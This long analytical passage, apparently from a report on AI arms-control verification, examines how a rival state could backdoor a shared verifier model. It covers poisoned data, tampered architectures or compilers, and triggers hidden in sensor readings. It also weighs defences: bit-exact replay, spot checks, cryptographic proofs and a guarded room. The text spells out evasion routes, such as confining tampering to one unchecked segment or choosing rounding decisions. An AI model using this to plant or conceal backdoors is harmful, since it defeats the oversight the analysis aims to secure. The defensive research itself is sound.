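A model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, can also contain a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023) describes designs in which part of the network responds to a trigger and passes a signal to the output, whatever values training gives the weights. An attacker could spread such a design by publishing code that others reuse without noticing the backdoor.

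*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, reports that backdoors in a model's architecture persist even after retraining on clean data. B could gather all the data, choose the seed and train the model on its own computers, and still get A's backdoor if it used A's architecture.

The layout is much shorter than a file of billions of weights, so B has a better chance of finding something wrong in it. Childress and colleagues list several ways to check the layout, including inspecting it, running it on many unusual inputs and proving some of its properties. They warn that all of these methods have trouble finding triggers that are well hidden or spread across several parts of the network.

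Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, found another use for such a backdoor. Servers often process several users' inputs in one batch to use the hardware more efficiently. The team, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, built language models in which one user could use a trigger to copy or replace another user's output in the same batch.

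In the running example, A could use this to frame B without altering B's evidence. A would only need one of its own records in the same batch as B's. B can prevent this by requiring the verifier to process one record at a time, which is slower.

Küchler and colleagues also propose a formal check. It numbers the records in a batch and labels each intermediate value in the calculation with the lowest and highest numbers of the records that could have affected it. A value that depends only on record 2 has the label (2, 2). Adding a value from record 3 changes the label to (2, 3), which shows that two records have mixed. If every output's label contains only its own record's number, the check proves that the layout keeps the records separate.

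The check covered 1,680 publicly available model files. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. The leaks came from a common way of compressing numbers and appeared to be accidental. The other 1,050 files got neither result. The checker needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation in the model, and each proof holds only for the input size tested.

A proof of this kind shows B that A's record cannot affect the verdict on B's record. It does not rule out a trigger that A has planted in its own record to change the verdict on that record, which is the easier fraud. The verdict on a record has to depend on that record's contents, so tracing the flow of information cannot distinguish a trigger from ordinary evidence.

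### Backdoors in the compiler

The check also depends on nobody having tampered with the compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. Küchler and colleagues cite 2024 work by Clifford and colleagues showing that a tampered compiler can insert a backdoor into a clean model, and that nobody can detect it by querying the compiled program. B's inspection of the weights and layout would not find the backdoor, because it would exist only in the compiled program.

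B could translate the agreed model with its own compiler and run every record on both versions. The scores may differ slightly because different chips round numbers differently, but a clear difference in the verdicts would justify an investigation. This works only if the two compilers are independent, because a backdoor in open-source components that both states use could affect both versions.

### Rules the two states could agree on

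States have negotiated shared equipment before. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft with standardised sensors over each other's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one itself. A standard verifier design would follow the same principle, although inspectors can measure a camera's resolution much more easily than they can rule out a few hundred poisoned records.

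| Rule | What it helps prevent | What the states give up |
|---|---|---|
| Either state can veto a data source | Data from sources that one side already distrusts | Useful data, and time if one side uses vetoes to stall |
| Only third parties supply data | Records that A or B wrote for the purpose | Most real records of how their data centres work |
| The data set is small enough to audit | Poison that a careful reader can recognise | Much of the model's ability |
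| The architecture is standard and public | A layout designed for this treaty with a hidden purpose | A's best designs |
| Neither state makes the starting model | A backdoor inherited from A or B | The strongest available starting point, or the cost of training a new one |

A veto does not help if a poisoned source looks respectable. Third-party data may not be independent either, since much of it comes from public websites that A can edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Using only copies archived before the negotiations began would exclude poison written for this treaty, but not poison that A had planted earlier for another purpose.

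Third parties also lack the most useful data, which are records of normal operation in A's and B's own data centres. Without them, a verifier may raise false alarms. Neutral instruments at sites in both countries could collect the records if both states accepted the loss of secrecy.

The last three rules are hard to satisfy together. A 13-billion-parameter model of the kind in the October 2025 study is trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 200 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 7,000 working years to read them once. One person could read 100,000 records of 500 words each in about two working years, and a team could do it in a month or so. But a language model trained from scratch on so little text would be far too weak to judge whether an explanation for a power surge is plausible.

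The states could therefore keep the data small and accept a simple verifier, start from a third country's model, or train a large model together on text that nobody has fully read. Starting from a third country's model would be the cheapest way to get a capable verifier, but A or B might have poisoned that model's training data, and the third country might have planted a backdoor of its own.

For the running example, a simple verifier may be the best choice, because most of the evidence is numerical and the states can calculate the total number of operations with ordinary arithmetic. A small model trained from scratch on instrument readings could look for large jobs split into many small ones. It would use a public architecture and keep each supplier's records in a separate group. Human inspectors would have to judge the written explanations. B would get a less capable verifier than A could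 have built alone, but it would know where every record and every line of the design came from.

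## Checking that the agreed training run is the one that took place

By this point A and B have agreed on the code, the architecture and the data, and have drawn a seed that neither could choose. A can still train a different model in private and deliver it instead. But the code, data and seed fix every step of an honest run, so there should be only one correct set of final weights. B could run the same program and compare the hash of its result with the hash of A's file.

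The difficulty is that two honest runs on different chips almost never end with identical weights.

### Why honest runs disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1  
65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

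The second line is 0 because the format has no number between −65,504 and −65,472, so −65,503 rounds back to −65,504. AI chips split each long sum among thousands of parallel units and combine the parts in an order that depends on the chip's design. In another of their examples, the same short calculation gives 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.002 on another.

These differences grow over a whole training run. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same model with the same seed on three types of NVIDIA chip and got three different models. Such models can be about equally accurate and still give very different answers to individual questions. B needs a run that repeats exactly, because if it accepted a near match, A could hide its tampering within the differences B allows.

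### Training that repeats to the last bit

One solution is to make every chip do its sums in the same order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Their software also fixes how chips round when they multiply and add in one operation, and it treats the very smallest numbers as zero because Apple's chips do. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how many machines share the work. Anyone can repeat any training step on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get the same bits.

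The run took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips, about five times as long as well-optimised standard software would have needed. The developers therefore trained on a tenth of the text used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and their model scored lower on a set of standard tests (25.4 against 31.9).

Another solution is to avoid rounding during the sum, so that the order doesn't matter. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 4-bit numbers, whose products are so coarse that a chip's normal 24 bits of working precision can nearly always hold the running total exactly. This was true for 99.2 per cent of results in their measurements, and the software recomputes any result it can't certify as exact. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. In tests on three models, exactness made each step take 12 to 60 per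 cent longer at the larger input sizes. The 200-step trial is short compared with OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, but the overhead is far lower.

Exact sums also suit two states that distrust each other's software. An exact sum has only one right answer, so B can write its own program from the specification and still expect a perfect match. If the states fixed the order of addition instead, B would have to copy A's order in every detail.

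Badash and colleagues imitate A's chip in software, without changing A's training. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips order and round their sums, and wrote a program that reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. A would lose no speed, and B would need to know only which chip A used. They have not yet built this into a full training run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) does something similar for running a finished language model, which could help B check the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning.

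In an older method by Srivastava and colleagues, both sides calculate with extra digits and then round. When a value falls close to a rounding boundary, A records which way it rounded, and B copies the choice. Srivastava and colleagues used this method to reproduce the training of an image classifier and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model, exactly on three types of chip. A's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual.

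The weak point is that A writes the rounding log. B had to copy about 21 rounding decisions from it in a typical GPT-2 step. If A knows which chip B will use, it can try rounding each one either way and privately choose among up to 2²¹ (about two million) versions of that step. Srivastava and colleagues reply that every version still uses the agreed data and settings, so A could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way. They are probably right, but the joint seed was meant to prevent such private searches, and the two methods used for OPEN-1B and CertiSum do not give A this choice.

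These checks are easier if both states use the same type of chip. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software that gives exactly repeatable results with minimal loss of speed. Its developers wanted repeatability to help them find faults. *DASH* (2026) reports that existing methods reduce speed by up to 37.9 per cent, and offers a faster one. But rival states may be unable or unwilling to buy the same chips.

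### Recomputing the whole run

If training is repeatable, B can redo the whole run. For OPEN-1B, that would take about 32,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, this would cost just under $100,000, which a government can easily afford.

B could also check the entire run in two days rather than a month by using around 810 chips at once. Donaghy and colleagues published the state of the model every 100 steps, so B could give each stretch of 100 steps to a different chip. At the speeds they report, one H100 would take about a day for most stretches and two days for the last ones, which use more data per step. Each stretch has to end on exactly the state where the next one begins. The saved states, including the optimiser's running averages, would fill about 13 terabytes.

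Full recomputation is the only method here that is certain to detect a single altered step while requiring B to trust nothing but its own computers. However, B has to see the code, the data and the weights, and A may object to that.

B also has to be sure of the software. The library that makes OPEN-1B repeatable is proprietary. If a library like this contained hidden code that altered the weights, both states would run it and get the same altered weights, so comparing them would not reveal the change. B should either insist on reading the source code or write its own version.

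A match confirms that A used the agreed ingredients, but it doesn't show that they were safe. For example, an audit can show that OPEN-1B's training run started from the seed 42, but not why anyone picked that seed.

### Settling a disagreement

If B's final hash differs from A's, the two sides can find the exact step where their runs diverged by using a procedure that Srivastava and colleagues adapted. Each side hashes its weights after every step, then builds a Merkle tree by hashing those hashes in pairs, level by level, until one hash remains at the top. If the top hashes differ, the two sides compare the pair below, follow the earliest branch that differs, and repeat until they reach a single step.

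For a run of 80,957 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find the disputed step. A neutral third state then has to rerun only that step, which for OPEN-1B would take about 15 minutes on a single H100. The third state therefore doesn't need large computers of its own to determine who was right.

A mismatch does not prove cheating. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya points out that a cosmic ray can cause one by flipping a single bit in memory, and that a cheat can use this as an excuse. If the training is repeatable, the states can mostly avoid arguing about the cause. They return to the last step on which they agreed, continue from there and keep the correct weights, whoever caused the error, so A gains nothing from the altered step and B does not have to accuse anyone.

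### Spot checks of the training record

If B can't repeat the whole training run, or A won't reveal all of it, B can check samples. A keeps a training record (the saved seeds, data order, code and intermediate weights), divides it into segments, and publishes a hash of the model's state at each boundary. B then picks segments at random, and A hands over what B needs to replay them.

If A has tampered with a share s of the segments and B replays k of them, B catches at least one with probability of at least

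1 − (1 − s)^k.

If 60 of a training run's 1,000 segments have been tampered with, spot-checking 50 segments catches the tampering about 95 per cent of the time. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) found that real spot checks roughly matched the formula behind this estimate, though the models tested had at most 500,000 parameters.

B must not reveal which parts of the run it will check until A has published the hashes, or A will know where it can tamper safely. Nguyen and colleagues choose the parts using random numbers that are generated only after the hashes are published. If B announces its checks as training goes along and A knows there will be only 50, A can tamper after the 50th without facing another check.

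The same team also tried to recognise dishonest training from its statistics, such as the size and direction of each correction to the weights. This caught crude sabotage, but a fabricated run that reused genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than an honest one, and only replaying segments of the training exposed it. The statistical check also took the most computation, because the inspector had to train a model of its own for comparison.

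An earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, worked much like this, except that the inspector accepted approximate matches. As Nguyen and colleagues note, other researchers then showed that a trainer could forge a passing record with less computation than honest training requires. Such forgeries exploit the tolerance for approximate matches, which exact replay removes.

### One doctored segment

B is much less likely to catch A if A tampers with only one segment. Checking 50 segments out of 1,000 then gives B a 5 per cent chance of finding the tampering. To raise that to 95 per cent, B would have to replay 950 segments, which is nearly as much work as replaying them all.

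A may need only one segment to plant a backdoor. A single step of OPEN-1B's training used 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens each, so the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in the 2025 poisoning study would easily fit into one step.

B should always replay the first segment and the last few, rather than leave them to random selection. The first replay should start from the seed, because the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues tamper only with the random starting values. The last few segments matter because little clean training follows to undo the effect of poisoned data added there, and because A could edit the weights at the very end.

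In the middle of the run, B still needs a way to link the segments it doesn't replay. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer commits to a single ordered list of states, so the same state ends one segment and starts the next. A can't swap the weights between segments but could still swap them within one.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) fingerprint the weights at every update by multiplying them by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the result. This is quick enough to do thousands of times. They prove that any change the fingerprint misses must affect more than a few weights. They also replay randomly chosen updates as a further check. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. It makes the record hard to rewrite afterwards, but a single dishonest update can still go undetected if it isn't replayed.

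The practical version creates another problem for B. An obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or extract its code. That assumption is reasonable if the trainer is a research group that wants to exaggerate its results, but a state could have its intelligence services work on the program for a year.

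B could also check how far the weights move in each segment. With OPEN-1B's training method, the learning rate largely determines the size of each correction, so B knows roughly what to expect and could demand a replay of any segment in which the weights move much further. This would catch A replacing the whole model, but probably not A adding a few hundred poisoned documents, because the corrections they cause are of ordinary size.

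Spot checks therefore protect against a backdoor mainly by deterrence. Cankaya's draft uses an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that a cheat who must stay hidden will be deterred if the chance of detection times the harm from being caught exceeds the expected gain. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, being caught has to hurt A at least 19 times as much as success would help it. If the backdoor conceals a forbidden weapons programme, I would not count on that margin, and I don't think negotiators should either.

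Cankaya designed the system mostly to check how states use finished models. A serious violation there takes a great many forbidden computations, so random checks are very likely to catch one. The draft leaves open whether random checks can deter backdoors.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A could instead give B a mathematical proof that the delivered weights came from the agreed code, data and seed. B can check the proof much faster than it could repeat the run. If the proof is zero-knowledge, B learns only that this is true, so A can keep the data and even the weights secret.

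The savings come from random tests. Suppose A says that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, X and Y, gives Z. Redoing this the usual way takes a billion multiplications. But B can pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and check whether

Z · r = X · (Y · r),

which takes three million. If the calculation uses remainders modulo a large prime p, a wrong Z passes with probability of at most 1/p. Modern proof systems build on tests of this kind to cover a whole calculation, including the parts that are not multiplications, and hide the numbers as well.

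This takes little work for B but an enormous amount for A. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues give a figure of 22 minutes for the same system, with 10 million parameters and 16 images. Liu and Sharma cite a newer system that takes less than a second per step at 10 million parameters.

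That is remarkable progress, but still far from useful. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, a model of OPEN-1B's size could take up to 160 seconds per step, or five months for the run. Proving time also grows with the amount of data in each step, and OPEN-1B used 4.7 million tokens per step. Liang and colleagues say that proving every training step of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

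Their own system handles models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it proves how a model scores on a test rather than how it was trained. A commits to the finished weights, B chooses some test passages, and A proves the model's score on them. Proving the main calculations takes about two minutes for the largest model. For B, this adds little to ordinary testing, which a backdoored verifier would also pass.

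These proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so the states would have to train in whole-number arithmetic or prove every rounding as well. Cankaya describes proving the rounding as an open problem even for running a finished model.

### Training on data neither side can see

Each state may have records that it wants the verifier to learn from but will not show the other state. Secure multi-party computation lets the two states compute a result from both sets of records without either seeing the other's.

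The simplest version splits every number into two random-looking shares. In an example with arithmetic modulo 100, A holds 12 and B holds 30. A splits 12 into 57 and 55, which add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100, and sends 55 to B. B splits 30 into 81 and 49 and sends 81 to A.

| | Share of 12 | Share of 30 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's computer | 57 | 81 | 38 |
| B's computer | 55 | 49 | 4 |

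The two sums add up to 42, the right answer, although neither computer received the other side's number. Addition is easy because each computer works alone, but multiplication requires the computers to exchange messages, and training a neural network is almost entirely multiplication.

For GPT-2, Srivastava and colleagues extrapolated from a protocol that other researchers had built for running the model. They estimated that training with an extended version would take about 40 times as long as their own method and need about 10,000 times as much data, or roughly 180 gigabytes per training step. Nobody trained the model that way. Protocols that withstand a participant who breaks the rules generally take more time and data than those that assume everyone follows them, and B would need the stronger kind.

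Secrecy also stops B from checking A's records for poisoned data. The states would have to rely on defences such as using separate groups of models for each supplier's data, and run those defences inside the protocol too.

### Trusted chips and a jointly guarded room

Some AI chips, including NVIDIA's H100, offer a secure enclave like the one in Rowstron's design. A could train the model inside the enclave and give B the chip's signed statement along with the weights. The chip runs at close to its normal speed, so training is faster than with the cryptographic methods, and the data stay hidden.

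But the signature is reliable only if the key inside the chip stays secret. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip, and A would have thousands of these chips in its own laboratories. B would also have to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to believe that any chip company can resist a foreign government, or its own. Researchers have hidden malicious functions in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no circuits for an inspector to find.

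Cankaya's draft therefore avoids any chip that both sides must trust. In this design, A's secrets go into a sealed and guarded room inside A's own data centre, and only a verdict comes out:

1. The room holds at least three sets of computers from different suppliers. A trusts one, B trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
2. B sends in a request for part of the record through a link that physically carries light in one direction only.
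3. A supplies the data. Glass splitters, which contain no electronics and which both sides can examine, send an identical copy to each set.
4. Each set repeats the calculation, and the three compare results.
5. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both states see exactly what was sent.

Fast AI chips are too complicated for B to vet completely, even in its own machines. A small, simple computer therefore gives the fast chip its task without the answer A reported, so a compromised chip can't simply copy that answer.

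Inspectors have used roughly similar rooms before. Arms-control researchers built systems that measure the radiation from a nuclear warhead and show the inspector only whether it passes. Repeating a training run takes far more computation, and the results from the three sets of computers will match only if the training repeats exactly on different hardware. OPEN-1B and CertiSum have only just made that practical.

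The main danger is to A, because B's computers would handle A's data and weights, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A machine could signal one bit by failing at a chosen moment, so the states would have to limit the number of failures they tolerate. The room does not exist yet. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of the full monitoring system below 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it watches, but has not settled how to install the equipment securely or even how to power it.

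### Opening every run but one

Cryptographers have another way to check secret work, called cut-and-choose. State A trains k models in the agreed way, each from its own seed, and publishes a hash of each model's record. The two states then draw one model at random, and A hands over the complete records of the others for B to recompute.

If A doctored one of the k runs, it escapes detection only if the draw leaves that run unopened. The probability of this is 1/k, or 5 per cent with 20 runs. If A doctored two or more, B will open at least one of them, because only one run stays unopened.

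This is much better than catching A 5 per cent of the time, but it requires 20 training runs by A and 19 recomputations by B. It's also odd that, under the agreement, B has to use the only one of the 20 models that it hasn't completely checked.

The only reason to accept this is that it keeps the last model's weights secret. A might want to hide them so that B can't use them to search for inputs that fool the verifier. A would also have to hide the seed, since anyone with the code, data and seed can rebuild the weights. A can do this by committing to its half of each seed, receiving B's half, and revealing its own half only for the runs that B opens. The data can't stay hidden, because all k runs use the same data and B sees it as soon as it opens one of them.

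### What would work for a verifier today

| Method | What B must trust | Cost | Largest demonstrated scale | Are A's secrets exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | Its own computers and the training software | A second run, with training slowed by 12% to about fivefold | 1.61 billion parameters for a full run built to be replayed; 8 billion for 200 steps | Yes, all of them |
| Spot checks | That A did not confine its tampering to unchecked segments | Up to 19% more training time, plus the replays | 2.02 billion parameters | Yes, in the checked segments |
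| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Cryptographic assumptions | Under a second to 22 minutes per step at 10 million parameters | About 10 million parameters | No |
| Multi-party computation | Its own computers and the protocol | About 40 times the time and 10,000 times the data | Only an estimate, for 117 million parameters | No |
| Trusted chips | The manufacturer, and that no key has leaked | Some loss of speed | Chips on sale, but none that rival states both trust | No, if the chip is sound |
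| Guarded room | Its own computers in the room, and the guards | Construction, guarding and repeated calculation | A design on paper | Only a verdict leaves |
| Opening all runs but one | Its own computers and a fair draw | k runs and k − 1 recomputations | The same as full recomputation, in principle | All but the last seed and weights |

For the small verifier proposed in the previous section, which reads instrument data and is trained from scratch, B should recompute the whole training run. Both states would know the data anyway. They could train the model at the same time, each in its own country, and compare hashes after every step. B would then use the copy its own computers produced, so it would no longer matter what A had done with the other one.

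A verifier that reads written explanations needs a larger model. Training one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens would take about five times as much computation as training OPEN-1B. At the same speed and assumed price, each run would cost roughly half a million dollars. Nobody has yet published a complete, exactly repeatable run of that size, but the obstacle is engineering rather than money.

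Secrecy is a harder problem than size. If A insists on hiding its training data, recomputation has to happen in the guarded room, which has yet to be built. The room would not have to be large, since OPEN-1B's 48 chips fitted into six machines. The cryptographic alternative currently works only for models more than a hundred times smaller than OPEN-1B.

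## Deciding whether to accept a model trained by one side

If the two states cannot repeat the training run, B has to accept or refuse a model that A trained alone. The argument for refusing any such model has four premises:

1. A can put a backdoor in the model.
2. B cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting the model.
3. A would gain from having one.
4. B has no other protection.

If all four hold, B depends on A's goodwill, and states negotiate verification because they do not want to depend on that.

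### A backdoor that inspection cannot rule out

A can almost certainly plant a backdoor. None of the white-box theorems covers a plain language model, but a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor in one.

It is less clear whether B can rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that with any classifier from an untrusted trainer, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed". Better scanners won't help where a white-box proof of undetectability holds, but B can refuse the kinds of model those proofs cover. With other models, A can still test its backdoors against the published scanners, so B should plan as if a backdoor could get through.

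That doesn't mean B should refuse the model. An inspection that tells B nothing leaves its estimate p of the chance of a backdoor where it was, and B's choice depends on p and on the stakes. Suppose that, compared with using no model, B gains G from a clean verifier and loses L from a backdoored one. B should accept the model if

(1 − p) · G > p · L, or p < G / (G + L).

If the loss would be 20 times the gain, p has to be below about 5 per cent. B can negotiate rules that make L smaller. It can also negotiate rules that make a backdoor less useful to A, which should lower p.

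How much risk to accept is a political decision. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. No seismologist had calculated either number. Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was a real possibility, but they treated it as disqualifying by making the most generous assumptions about how well it would work. Opponents of an AI treaty could use the backdoor theorems in the same way. But they would have a somewhat better case, because digging a cavity is difficult and may leave other traces, while a trainer can add a backdoor easily and in private.

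### What A would gain

States have planted backdoors in equipment that other governments relied on. The Swiss firm Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments for decades after the Second World War. Schneier (2020) recounts in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the firm together and rigged its machines in order to read customers' messages.

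The state that trains the model might insert a backdoor even if it has no plan to cheat. It is training the model anyway, and a later government could use the backdoor if it wanted to.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) argue in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that reciprocity discourages abuse. Under most treaties, the state hosting an inspection will soon be the inspector, so it has a reason not to abuse its position as host. Reciprocity is a weaker deterrent to planting a backdoor, because the other state may never notice the backdoor and so never retaliate.

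How much A gains from a backdoor depends mostly on how B uses the model's verdicts. If B closes a case whenever the model outputs "compliant", A can hide a forbidden training run with one trigger. If B also has power meters, informants and human inspectors, the trigger removes only one of several ways to catch A.

### Hidden switches in arms-control equipment

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with radiation detectors. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, describes a "hidden switch" that lets an adversary make a device work correctly in tests and give altered results in use. Tolk warns that performance testing will not find the switch, but doesn't conclude that inspectors must give up such devices. Tolk recommends, among other precautions, buying parts anonymously, sealing the equipment, and taking randomly chosen units to a trusted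 laboratory. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the system together and that the host check several copies. The inspector would then pick one copy to use and another to take home and examine.

Inspecting randomly selected units can expose one that differs from the agreed design. This does not help B with A's model, because every copy of the file is identical and B has no clean original to compare it with. MacArthur and colleagues also want to ban "black boxes", meaning any part that the other side does not fully understand. A strict ban would exclude every large neural network.

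### Two models and two decision rules

B's most direct protection is to train its own model. Suppose each state trains a verifier and publishes a hash of its weights before any evidence arrives, and both models are run on every record. Suppose also that each model misses 5 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant records, and that their errors are independent.

If a flag from either model counts, the miss rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent, because both models must miss the violation, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. If both models must flag a record, the miss rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 0.02² = 0.04 per cent.

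The table adds what happens if A's model has a backdoor. Its last column assumes a third model, equally accurate, from a neutral state.

| | Either flag counts | Both must flag | Two of three must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed, no backdoor | 0.25% | 9.75% | 0.7% |
| Compliant records flagged, no backdoor | 4% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| A's violations missed when A uses its backdoor | 5% | 100% | 9.75% |
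| B's compliant records flagged when A uses its backdoor | 100% | 2% | 4% |

If a flag from either model is enough to establish a violation, A cannot hide a violation from B's model, but it can accuse B at will. If both models must flag, A can always clear itself, but it can convict B falsely only if B's model also makes a mistake. These figures also apply if each state runs its model in private and A lies about the verdict. With three models, no state can decide a case alone unless the neutral state secretly sides with A.

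B can also make limited use of a model it does not trust. A has no reason to train a model that falsely incriminates A, so B can take it seriously when the model flags A's records. For the same reason, A would find it awkward to dispute its own model's finding that B is compliant. B should ignore the model only when its verdict suits A.

### What a flag should set off

Suppose the two models read 1,000 records a year and one record shows a violation. If a flag from either model counts, the states can expect about 40 false flags and one correct one, so only 2.5 per cent of flags are correct. If both models must flag a record, about 69 per cent are correct. Neither rate is high enough to justify a penalty without further evidence.

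Baker and colleagues list milder responses to ambiguous evidence. A state can first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts. It can then investigate the site, ask for more intrusive access, or in an extreme case demand that the other side switch off its computers during the inquiry. They also suggest partial penalties, to deter a state from splitting one serious violation into many ambiguous ones.

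In the running example, a flag from one model could lead to a request for clarification, and flags from both to an inspection. Only the inspectors' findings could lead to a penalty. A would then gain much less from framing B. It could still harass B with questions, though, and inspections might expose B's secrets. The treaty could limit both problems by giving each state a fixed number of challenges and charging A for every false flag its model raises. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. Under a similar limit, A and B could not inspect every flag if there were 40 false ones a year.

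Milder responses to flags do nothing about concealment, because B would not ask about a record that wasn't flagged. B should therefore use some of its inspections on sites that no model has flagged. Otherwise, A would know that B would not visit a site judged "compliant".

### Models that fail together

Separately built systems often fail on the same cases. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating. Across a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous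 parts of the specification. A treaty's definition of a violation is also a specification, so both states' models could go wrong on the same unclear clause.

Language models from different companies share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

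If ρ is the correlation between the two verifiers' misses, both miss a violation with probability

0.05² + ρ · 0.05 · 0.95.

With ρ = 0.77, the rate at which both models miss is 3.9 per cent, about 16 times the rate for independent models and not much better than the 5 per cent for B's model alone. If false alarms were equally correlated, the false alarm rate when both must flag would rise from 0.04 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. Forecasting is a different task from treaty verification, and the errors of verifiers trained on each state's own data might be less correlated, but nobody has measured this.

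A second model can still help. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given.

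B should therefore test both models on the same known violations and count how often both miss the same one. It could also train its own model on different evidence, such as power readings instead of job logs. Even then, the 5 per cent miss rate is an average over test violations, and A can choose which violations to commit. A can search for violations that its own model misses through ordinary error rather than a backdoor, and if the two models make similar errors, B's model will miss some of these too.

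### Who controls what the model reads

A trigger has no effect until it reaches the model, and sealed sensors would stop A from writing one into its own records. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a system from Sandia National Laboratories that combines authentication channels supplied by the different parties. Each party needs to trust only its own part, and nobody can forge a reading undetected unless all of them collude. The method assumes that the sensor is sound. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking this by giving the equipment physical challenges and looking for unexpected responses. Such tests could expose a doctored sensor, but they would be very unlikely to find a secret trigger in the model.

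Sealed sensors also bring B closer to the case for which Christiano and colleagues proved a defence, where the attacker does not choose the trigger. But A still controls the machines the sensors measure, and could run them in a pattern that carries a message. A thousand meters that report every hour produce 720,000 readings in a 30-day month. If A can control one bit per thousand readings, it has 720 bits, enough for a 512-bit signature.

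B can reduce this capacity by agreeing on a short, coarse format. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the Open Skies Treaty similarly limited its sensors to a set resolution. Twelve readings of three digits each hold about 120 bits, too few for a 512-bit signature but enough for a simpler trigger. A record of four such readings has only a trillion possible values. If B had 1,000 chips that each checked a million records a second, it could test a small model on every possible input in about 17 minutes. That test would find any trigger, but B would learn very little from four readings about what a data centre had done.

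Some triggers need no action from A at the time of use. For example, a backdoor could make the model clear every record from a certain site after a certain date. B should remove names and dates from the records and check whether verdicts change when it swaps the two states' site labels. If written explanations do not go to human inspectors, B could have its own model rewrite them before the verifier sees them.

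These controls protect B better against false accusations than against concealment, because A still runs the machines that produce the evidence about itself.

### Finding a backdoor after A has used it

B should keep the weights and every record the model reads. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing such data costs about 0.01 per cent as much as processing it with a large model. If A objects to handing over sensitive records, it could keep them encrypted on its own territory and give B their hashes.

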